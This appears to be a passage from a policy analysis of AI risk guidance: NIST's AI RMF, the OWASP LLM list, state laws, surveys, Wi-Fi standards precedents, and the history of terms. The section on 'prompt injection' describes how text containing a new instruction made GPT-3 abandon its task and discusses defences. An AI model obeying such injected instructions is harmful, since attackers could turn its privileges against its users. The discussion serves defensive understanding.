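The defence in Texas is narrow. The law forbids, among other things, developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that breaks it can avoid liability if it discovers the violation through its own internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's profile or a similar framework. If it discovers the violation through testing or a user's complaint, it can avoid liability without following the profile.

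The attorney general must also give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem and documents the fix within that time. The profile therefore matters most for violations that a company cannot fix, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each. This gives companies only a fairly weak reason to follow the profile.

Montana requires less. An operator that lets AI control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and must consider the AI RMF or an alternative when doing so. An operator could consider the framework and still reject most of it. The legislature also cited "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001. The error probably does no harm, since operators can choose another framework, but only the legislature can correct it.

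Colorado's original AI act let companies that used AI for important decisions about people show "reasonable care" by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. The new law requires companies to tell people when AI influences a decision about them and, where commercially reasonable, to offer a human review of a bad result. It doesn't mention NIST. A pending legal challenge from the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies that adopted the AI RMF because of the original act may keep their procedures, but Colorado law will no longer give them a reason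 to.

None of the three legislatures specified a version. This is sensible in one way, because a law that named the 2024 profile would still refer to that version after NIST had corrected it. The OWASP list names exact versions in its appendix, but that works better for describing a fixed text than for setting companies' current obligations.

Following the latest version also has drawbacks. If NIST publishes a new profile next year, the test for the Texas defence will change the same day, and the Texas law gives companies no time to adjust. The test will also change, without a vote in Texas, if NIST removes material on the White House's instructions. For now, though, the "most recent" profile is still the first edition, from July 2024, so a legislature that wanted current guidance has a text with no entry for AI agents.

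Software companies also build NIST's guidance into their products. Apptega, which sells compliance software, offers the generative AI profile as an assessment with one question per control and one task per question. This could help a company that has no specialist to interpret about 200 actions. But it also makes the checklist problem that SIIA described more likely, because a customer given a long task list may complete every task, including those that don't apply.

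### What organisations do differently

Surveys are the main evidence of what organizations do, and three from 2026 are relevant. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, published *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*. *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind*, in Risk & Insurance, reports on a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher. Compliance Week ran its *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* with the software vendor konaAI.

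| Survey | Who answered | Commercial interest | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, security, privacy and related fields | Sells training and certificates | 12% have a documented and regularly tested way to shut down AI; 33% train all employees |
| Gallagher | More than 1,200 businesses worldwide | Sells insurance and risk advice | 43% have no formal AI risk management framework; 62% have trained employees |
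| Compliance Week and konaAI | 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders | Run with a vendor | Over 83% use AI tools; about 25% have a strong governance framework |

All three organisations can profit from the finding that companies are unprepared. Respondents were also describing their own employers, and their answers depend a lot on the wording of the question. Gallagher's figures suggest that more than half of businesses have a formal framework, whereas only about a quarter of the Compliance Week group have a "strong" one. Both figures may be right if many frameworks are weak. The Compliance Week survey was also smaller, and even if its 193 respondents had been a random sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 19% to 31%.

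The bigger problem is that these figures don't show which framework a business uses. A business that told Gallagher it had one could have meant the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a short document written by its own lawyers. The surveys show how much organisations do about AI risk, but not how much of it they do because of NIST or OWASP.

ISACA's survey question about shutting down AI comes closest to testing whether organisations follow a particular piece of advice. In version 1.0 of the AI RMF, NIST advised organisations to have a way to switch off an AI system that doesn't behave as intended, and to make someone responsible for doing so. More than three years later, ISACA found that only 12% of respondents had a documented shutdown process that they tested regularly. Another 56% did not know how long it would take to halt a system after a security incident.

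This is discouraging, since the advice is simple and doesn't depend on any unsettled science. But the result is a weak test of the framework. ISACA's criterion was stricter than NIST's, because an organisation can have a way to switch off its AI without regularly testing that mechanism. Some of the respondents' employers may never have looked at the AI RMF, and the figure might have been 5% if the framework didn't exist. Comparing organisations that use the framework with those that don't would show whether it helps, and ISACA can already reach enough people to attempt this.

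In the same poll, the share of organisations that train all their employees in AI rose from 22% in 2025 to 33% in 2026. Guidance may have contributed, but so might customers, insurers, new laws or the large number of employees who had started using AI.

### A simulation of the AI RMF at a lender

Simons and Broniatowski tried to find out where the AI RMF might fail when people use it to make decisions. They gave the framework to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and had it play four people at a consumer lender: a senior executive, the executive of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. Each character dealt with two systems, a conventional model that scored loan applications and an LLM "copilot" that helped staff assess them. For each system, the character had to respond to three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to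 a protected group, and a gradual slide into relying too much on the system. Five runs of each combination produced 120 responses, which an LLM then scored.

The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own jobs. They had more trouble getting a warning to someone with the authority to act, and getting that person's decision back to the people who had to carry it out. The framework also suited the scoring model better than the copilot, because a lender can check a scoring model's thresholds, while the copilot's risk depends partly on how much the staff trust it and what they write down.

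The simulation can't show what real lenders do, and Simons and Broniatowski did not intend it to. Their finding that reducing risk was harder than producing useful governance is also partly a product of the method. They counted a response as reducing risk only if the governance was useful and a further mechanism made harm less likely or less serious, so risk reduction was bound to be rarer than useful governance.

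The difference between the two lending systems is more informative, because the scoring method did not guarantee it. It suggests that a framework finished in January 2023 fits the AI of that time better than the AI that companies have bought since. If interviews at real lenders confirmed this, NIST would have a good technical reason to revise the framework before 2028.

### No study of outcomes

No published study seems to compare the harms suffered by organisations that follow the OWASP list, the AI RMF or its profiles with those suffered by similar organisations that don't. People on both sides of the argument about early publication are therefore guessing about the most important question, which is whether following these documents reduces harm.

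Two of the list's leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), did the closest work in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They compared the experts' ranking with the incident records and found weak agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of judgements agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, was about 0.20, and the 90% interval included zero. This comparison can't show whether readers of the list are safer, and the "defense effect" that OWASP describes makes the result hard to interpret even as a test of the ranking.

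A proper comparison would have to be large. Suppose that 10% of companies building on LLMs have a serious incident each year, and that following the OWASP list cuts this to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of companies needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

The study would need 6,400 companies in all, each willing to report its incidents honestly. If the list halved the rate, to 5%, about 430 companies in each group would be enough. A large benefit should be fairly easy to detect, but a modest one, which may be more likely, could go unnoticed for years.

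A larger sample would not correct for the fact that companies choose whether to follow guidance. Companies that read the OWASP list probably also have better engineers and more cautious managers, so they would have fewer incidents even if the list were useless. They may also report more incidents because they look for them.

An experiment would avoid both difficulties. Researchers could ask a few dozen teams of programmers to build the same LLM application, give the OWASP list to half of them at random, and then have testers attack all the applications without knowing which teams had the list. A third group could receive the 2025 edition, which would show whether the revision had made the list more useful. The researchers would count weaknesses instead of real harms, but the evidence would be much better than anything that exists now, and the experiment wouldn't cost much by the standards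 of the industry.

### Draft 802.11n

Two completed Wi-Fi cases show what happened after people relied on an unfinished standard. In both, the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that tests products and licenses the Wi-Fi logo, certified equipment before the engineering association IEEE had finished the standard.

IEEE began work on 802.11n, a much faster form of Wi-Fi, in 2003. By 2006 manufacturers were selling equipment based on the first full draft, although that draft failed its ballot in May of that year, getting less than half the votes when it needed three-quarters. These early devices often failed to reach the higher speeds when used with those from other makers, and some disrupted older networks nearby.

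The second draft passed its ballot in early 2007, and the Alliance started certifying products against it that June. It tested equipment from different makers together, so buyers knew that devices with its logo would work with each other. IEEE ratified the final standard in September 2009. The Alliance kept its core requirements the same and let makers of products certified to the draft use the new label without retesting. The older devices lacked some optional features, such as a third simultaneous data stream, but they worked with the new ones.

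Buyers therefore got faster Wi-Fi about two years early and lost very little. Waiting would not have kept unfinished products off the market, because manufacturers had started selling them a year before the Alliance began certifying them. Certification brought some order to a market that already existed. Advocates of early publication make the same argument about companies that deploy AI.

But the Alliance did wait for the second draft. Certifying the first would have put its logo on a design that most of the committee had not accepted. By mid-2007, the main technical disputes were over, and the manufacturers on the committee had a strong incentive to keep the final text compatible with the millions of devices they were selling. That pressure helped buyers because the draft was good, but it would have made mistakes in a bad draft harder to remove.

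The Wi-Fi case applies best to AI documents meant to let tools work together, such as the bill of materials or NIST's draft on documenting models and datasets. If two programs can't read each other's records, their developers will find out quickly and can fix the format. The case applies poorly to guidance on risk, where mistakes are harder to notice and can do more damage. By contrast, a Wi-Fi device that can't connect at the new speed can usually drop back to an older, slower form of Wi-Fi.

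### WPA and the retirement of TKIP

The other case is about security, so it is closer to AI guidance. Early Wi-Fi networks used an encryption scheme called WEP. In 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described a weakness that let an eavesdropper recover a network's key, and free software that did this was available within weeks. IEEE was already working on a replacement, 802.11i, but it was years from completion, and its best design needed new hardware.

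The Alliance took the parts of the draft that were ready and issued them as Wi-Fi Protected Access, or WPA. It announced WPA in October 2002 and certified the first products in the spring of 2003, more than a year before IEEE approved 802.11i in June 2004. WPA's core was TKIP, a method designed to run on existing equipment after a software update. TKIP kept WEP's cipher but used a different key for every packet and added a check against forged messages. Its designers knew that old hardware could manage only a weak check, so they had a network shut down for a minute if it detected two forgeries within a minute.

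TKIP lasted about as long as anyone could have hoped. The first practical attack came in November 2008, when Martin Beck and Erik Tews showed that an attacker could decode a short packet in about 15 minutes and then send a few forged ones, but could not recover the network's key. By then, Tews and two colleagues could recover a WEP key in about a minute. For five years, people who had switched to WPA were much safer than people who had stayed with WEP. Many switched without buying anything, though owners whose manufacturers never wrote an update could not.

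A data theft at the US retailer TJX gives some idea of the harm at stake. From July 2005, intruders stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards. Canadian privacy commissioners investigated and reported that the intruders might have got in through the wireless networks of two stores. They criticised TJX for taking too long to replace WEP. This is only one incident, and by 2005 TJX could also have chosen the finished standard, but AI guidance lacks this kind of evidence about consequences.

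The trouble with WPA was retiring TKIP, a stopgap intended for a year or two that was still in wide use after ten. The Alliance began certifying products with the stronger method from 802.11i, under the name WPA2, in September 2004, and made WPA2 compulsory for newly certified products in March 2006. But many of these products also accepted TKIP so that older devices could connect. IEEE formally deprecated TKIP in 2012. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens surveyed encrypted networks for a paper published in 2013 and found that about seven in ten still allowed it.

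This left owners of new equipment with slower connections as well as weaker security. The final 802.11n standard did not allow its fast modes with TKIP, so a router left on the old setting ran at the old speed. The restriction was rather effective at making people upgrade, though this was unintended, because they notice a slow connection sooner than a weak cipher.

The example of WPA supports publishing early when people are already exposed to an attack, the interim measure clearly improves on what they have, and a replacement is on its way. Advice to limit what an LLM can access meets the first two conditions, and testers could confirm the improvement by attacking the same product with and without the limits.

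TKIP's designers knew what was wrong with WEP and had a better method to replace it nearly finished. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make an LLM separate instructions from data, so an interim measure for AI may have to last longer than TKIP did, and its writers can't tell readers when to stop using it.

OWASP and NIST also have no equivalent of the Wi-Fi logo, which the Alliance could withhold from products that did not support the newer method. The Texas law comes closest, because a company that still follows an old edition of the profile may lose its defence when NIST publishes a new one. But withholding the logo affected only new products, and the owners of existing routers kept TKIP in use.

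## Do provisional terms become fixed?

TKIP stayed in use for a decade because replacing it meant changing router settings and sometimes buying new devices. Words also become harder to replace, even without anything to buy, as people build software, laws and habits around them.

### How a term becomes costly to change

Changing provisional terms creates work once people have built them into their tools. Garak is a free LLM testing program that NVIDIA now maintains. In 2024, its developers labelled many of its tests with OWASP numbers such as "owasp:llm06", without a year. OWASP changed the meaning of LLM06 that November and again in August 2026. After each change, somebody has to update the labels or leave them wrong, and anyone comparing old test reports with new ones has to know which OWASP list each report used.

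Mappings add to the work, because whenever OWASP changes the scope of a risk, somebody should check its links to other frameworks again.

Laws are slower to change than software, and the Texas, Montana and Colorado laws identify NIST's guidance by its title. They refer to the latest version, which covers new editions, but if NIST publishes its revised framework under a different title, companies and courts may have to decide whether it is the latest version of the old one. A serious dispute is unlikely because the Texas and Montana laws also accept other recognised frameworks.

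Training material goes out of date without anyone noticing. Wilson's O'Reilly book, which has a chapter on the OWASP list, came out in autumn 2024, shortly before OWASP released the list's 2025 edition. Nobody can correct the copies already sold. People who learned the old list may later vote on the new one, which is one possible reason prompt injection has stayed at the top.

A better word can lose even without any of these obstacles, because people want their readers to understand them. Suppose that a writer gains *a* by using a more accurate word, and would lose *k* if no reader knew it. If a share *s* of readers know the word, it is worth using when

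a > k(1 − s).

With invented values of 1 for *a* and 4 for *k*, using the new word is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of readers know it. But readers learn a word by seeing it, so if every writer waits for that point, nobody will start using it. Writers can avoid most of the loss by giving both words, although this also keeps the old one in use.

Lasting terms are often useful. Analysts benefit if CWE-1427 still refers to the same flaw in ten years. A lasting term does harm when it leads people to do the wrong thing, so a fair test is to ask what someone who knew only the name would do.

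### "Prompt injection"

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post of 12 September 2022. He later credited a Twitter user who had asked in May 2022 whether anyone could do "the equivalent of sql injection" to services built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model.

The day before Willison's post, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3 would abandon a translation if the text contained an instruction to do something else. Developers were building services by joining their own instructions and the user's text into a single string. Websites are open to SQL injection when programmers combine database commands and user text in the same way, so Willison called it the "obvious parallel".

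The parallel also suggested a fix. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in LLMs, but wrote that he had "no idea how feasible" it was. He soon added that one GPT-3 model already accepted instructions and input separately, but that attackers could still get through. On 13 April 2023, he added that the fix looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the LLMs of the time.

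Willison had therefore withdrawn the hopeful part of the comparison eleven weeks before OWASP published version 0.5 of its list, which advised filtering out malicious prompts. His correction was in the same post as the name, but by then the name and the comparison had been public for a long time. Four days after Willison's post, Hackaday (2022) opened its article on the attack by asking what SQL injection and GPT-3 prompts had in common. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* later used the same comparison in its headline about a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), though the comparison may have been the security company's own rather than the NCSC's.

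In December 2025, the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. Many security professionals who know web applications well had assumed that the attacks were alike. A database treats commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. An LLM has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far.

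David C suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers who thought of prompt injection this way would probably spend less time looking for forbidden phrases and more time limiting what the model can do. David C recommends, for example, that a model reading somebody's text have no more privileges than that person. An assistant would then have no access to sensitive tools while reading email from strangers.

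The comparison with SQL injection may still help predict how the problem will spread, though it may mislead people about how to fix it. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults. He fears that companies are repeating this with generative AI.

David C still calls the attack "prompt injection", even in the title, which is sensible because the people who most need the warning would not search for "confusable deputy". OWASP also kept the name when it dropped its filtering advice. Both examples show that an issuer can correct the advice without replacing the term.

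MITRE classed prompt injection (CWE-1427) as command injection, although CWE already had an entry for confused deputies (CWE-441). That decision will be harder to correct. Tools that group flaws by family will keep counting prompt injection with the attacks that David C wants people to distinguish it from.

People also disagree about what "prompt injection" covers. In an explanation preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, Willison limits the term to attacks on applications that combine trusted and untrusted text, and excludes jailbreaking. OWASP's 2023 list, however, used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. Two organisations could therefore count prompt injections in the same set of incidents and get different totals.

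There is little evidence that the name itself causes bad decisions. David C relies on conversations with colleagues, and OWASP might have made the same mistake in its early advice under any name. Researchers could test this by describing the attack to developers in identical words, calling it "prompt injection" for half of them and "confusable deputy" for the rest, and asking which defence they would build first. If 40% chose filtering under the first name and 25% under the second, about 150 developers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

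### "Confabulation" and "hallucination"

In its generative AI profile, NIST used "confabulation" for false content that a model presents with confidence. It chose this term over the colloquial "hallucination" because "hallucination" makes an AI system sound human.

"Confabulation" is probably more accurate than "hallucination". A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. Neurologists say that patients with damaged memories confabulate when they fill the gaps with invented events and believe them. But this word also comes from human medicine, so NIST's objection still applies.

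NIST was also late, publishing its profile eight months after Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year in November 2023, with a new definition for AI. The older word has remained common since then. OpenAI researchers titled a 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Version 1.0 of OWASP's list gave both "hallucination" and "confabulation", and the 2025 edition named hallucination as a major cause of misinformation.

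These examples suggest that "hallucination" prevailed, but they don't show by how much. To measure this, researchers could count how often each word appears each year in company policies and in the abstracts of papers on language models. If "confabulation" became more common after July 2024 only in documents that cite NIST, the agency changed its readers' vocabulary but not the field's.

The choice of the word "hallucination" seems to matter little, because someone who knew only the word would still expect a model to produce false statements and have reason to check its output. "Prompt injection" is more worrying because it can suggest a defence that doesn't work.

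### "Super intelligence" by order

President Trump tried to change the term "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and a Google Scholar search for it now returns about 7.42 million results, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a WIRED article.

Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025 and tried "supreme intelligence" that December, according to *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). He announced "super intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. In a poll on his social network, 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured it over "superior intelligence". The order telling US agencies to use the term cites no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*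 (Stanciuc, 2026).

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on 29 September. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents wherever the law allows. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order applies only to new material, so existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order also keeps the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set.

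That definition is so broad that a program that scores loan applications now counts as "super intelligence" (SI). OCC (2026), a framework from the US bank regulator, sets out how examiners should evaluate banks' use of SI in lending, payments and fraud detection. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Someone who knew only that an ordinary product was called "super intelligence" could badly overestimate what it can do.

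A small count gives some idea of how far agencies have complied. It covers seven federal documents and web pages that their issuers published or updated after the order:

| Document or page | New term | Old term still present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's main page on the subject | In the title | Yes, in "AI Risk Management Framework" |
| NIST's draft classification of attacks | In the abstract | Yes, among the keywords |
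| NIST's notice of a workshop report | Throughout | No |
| Guide to incidents by NIST and two security agencies | In the title and definitions | None found |
| Bank regulator's framework | In the summary and headings | None found |
| State Department page on supply chains | Once in the description | Yes, four times |
| Energy Department announcement of research awards | In the title | Yes, in half of 12 project names |

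All seven examples contain the new term, and at least four also contain the old one. The sample is small and not random. The last two examples come from *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Giella was looking for mixed usage but still found that officials had mostly complied.

Some of the mixture of old and new terms is deliberate or unavoidable. According to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026), the department extended the order to emails, speeches and job titles but told staff to preserve legal language and historical records. NIST didn't rename its AI RMF on its *Super intelligence* page, probably because thousands of other documents use that name. Hamin's draft classification of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still includes "artificial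 intelligence" in its keywords, which helps people searching for the older term find it.

Other changes make documents harder to trace. The 2025 edition of the classification was numbered NIST AI 100-2, but the new draft is SP 2400-102. A reader who follows the old number could miss the new edition, though the order may not be why the number changed. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026, four months before the order. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) now describes it using "SI", a term the participants had no reason to use. SI is also the abbreviation for the international system of metric units, on which NIST is the US authority.

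The government has renamed institutions too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, refers to the NIST centre that asked for advice on AI agents in January as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, before June 2025, the AI Safety Institute.

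Outside the executive branch, the order has had less effect. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, said that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near superintelligence. Some technology executives have used the new term, and Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. But this doesn't show that they find the new term clearer, because their companies depend on Trump's government for contracts and permits, and he has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

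In the formula, the order adds a penalty for using the old word, but only for people whom the president can punish or reward. It can therefore quickly change the wording of an agency's new documents. After ten weeks, nobody can tell whether it will change usage anywhere else, or whether agencies would keep the new term if a later president revoked the order. The White House science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition to Congress, which could make the change last longer.

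The change could cause confusion about safety. Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for a ban on superintelligence, while federal officials following the order's definition use nearly the same word for spam filters. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by defining the term in each bill, but people who read only a headline will not see the definition.

### Old OWASP numbers in new texts

OWASP changes its readers' vocabulary without having to instruct them, by reassigning its numbered labels to different subjects. The 2026 edition, released on 3 August, reassigned eight of the ten labels. Only LLM01, prompt injection, has kept the same subject through the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions.

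Two of the ten labels in the 2025 edition refer to the same risks in the 2026 edition, and only one of the ten in version 1.1 does. If a report cites any of the other labels without a year, a reader who looks it up in the 2026 edition will find the wrong risk.

LLM06 shows what this can mean in practice:

| Text | Date | Risk behind LLM06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 0.5, cited in the US health department's advisory | July 2023 | Permission Issues |
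| Version 1.1 | October 2023 | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 2025 edition, still on OWASP's main page for the list two years later | November 2024 | Excessive Agency |
| 2026 edition | August 2026 | Unbounded Consumption |

If a contractor tells a bank that it has "fixed LLM06", the bank could think the contractor has stopped data leaks, limited an agent's permissions, or capped the cost of running the model. The claim could be true in any of these senses. OWASP adds the year to its labels, as in "LLM06:2025", which prevents the confusion if people use the whole label, but many will drop the year because the short form is easier to say.

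Citing the list without naming an edition is fairly safe for prompt injection. David C called prompt injection OWASP's number one attack in December 2025, and it still is. A similar sentence about any other risk would probably have been wrong within a year.

The share of citations that are stale is still unknown, but researchers could estimate it from a random sample of 200 web pages that mention an OWASP LLM number. For each page, they would record when it was last updated, whether it names an edition, and which risk it describes. The estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Pages last updated before August 2026 should be counted separately, since an old page that states its date isn't misleading anyone. The pages that matter most are those updated after the new edition came out that still present the old numbers as current.

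### Names that did change

OWASP's record is the best evidence against the idea that early terms become permanent. Most of the headings in Wilson's first draft were gone within weeks, and contributors have since renamed, merged or dropped several others.

These changes were easy for OWASP because other people do most of the resulting work. Its editors can rename an entry in an afternoon, but thousands of readers then have to update their slides, tests and contracts. A term can therefore be hard to replace in general use even if its publisher can easily change the original document.

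MITRE avoids this problem by identifying each flaw with a number that doesn't describe or rank it, so the number can't become inaccurate when researchers learn more. MITRE rewrote parts of CWE-1039, on altered images and sounds, in 2025 and again in 2026, and records that cite the number still point to the right entry. By contrast, "LLM06" includes a rank and "prompt injection" includes a theory of how the attack works, so either can become misleading as the field develops.

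Stable numbers also have drawbacks. They are hard to remember and easy to mistype, as the records filed under 1427 instead of 427 suggest. If MITRE changed a definition substantially, older records would keep the number even though the people who wrote them had meant the old definition. MITRE has not yet made such a change to its newer AI entries, so nobody knows how well the system would work if it did.

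### Which safeguards work

| Safeguard | Example | How well it seems to work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent number | CWE | Well, though large changes of meaning remain untested |
| Exact version in each citation | OWASP's appendix | Well for old texts, but somebody must update the mappings |
| Year in the label | LLM06:2025 | Well if readers copy it |
| Old and new names together | "Confabulation" with "hallucination" | Readers understand both, but the old name survives |
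| Old format alongside the new one | CWE 4.21 with 5.0 | Gives tool makers time to adapt |
| Warning that a term may change | CWE-1426 | Probably weak, since analysts often ignore similar warnings |
| Order from above | "Super intelligence" | Fast inside agencies, limited outside them |

The permanent number is the most promising of these, and OWASP could adopt it without giving up its ranking. Each risk would get a number that never changes, and each edition would list those numbers in order of importance. Tools could store the permanent numbers, and managers could still use the ranking to see which risks to worry about first. OWASP's editors have already done some of the necessary sorting for their crosswalk.

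When OWASP merged or dropped an entry, it would mark the old number as retired and point to any replacement. This would also have exposed the gap left when the 2025 edition absorbed Model Theft, because the editors would have had to name an entry that covers stolen model files or admit that the list no longer had one.
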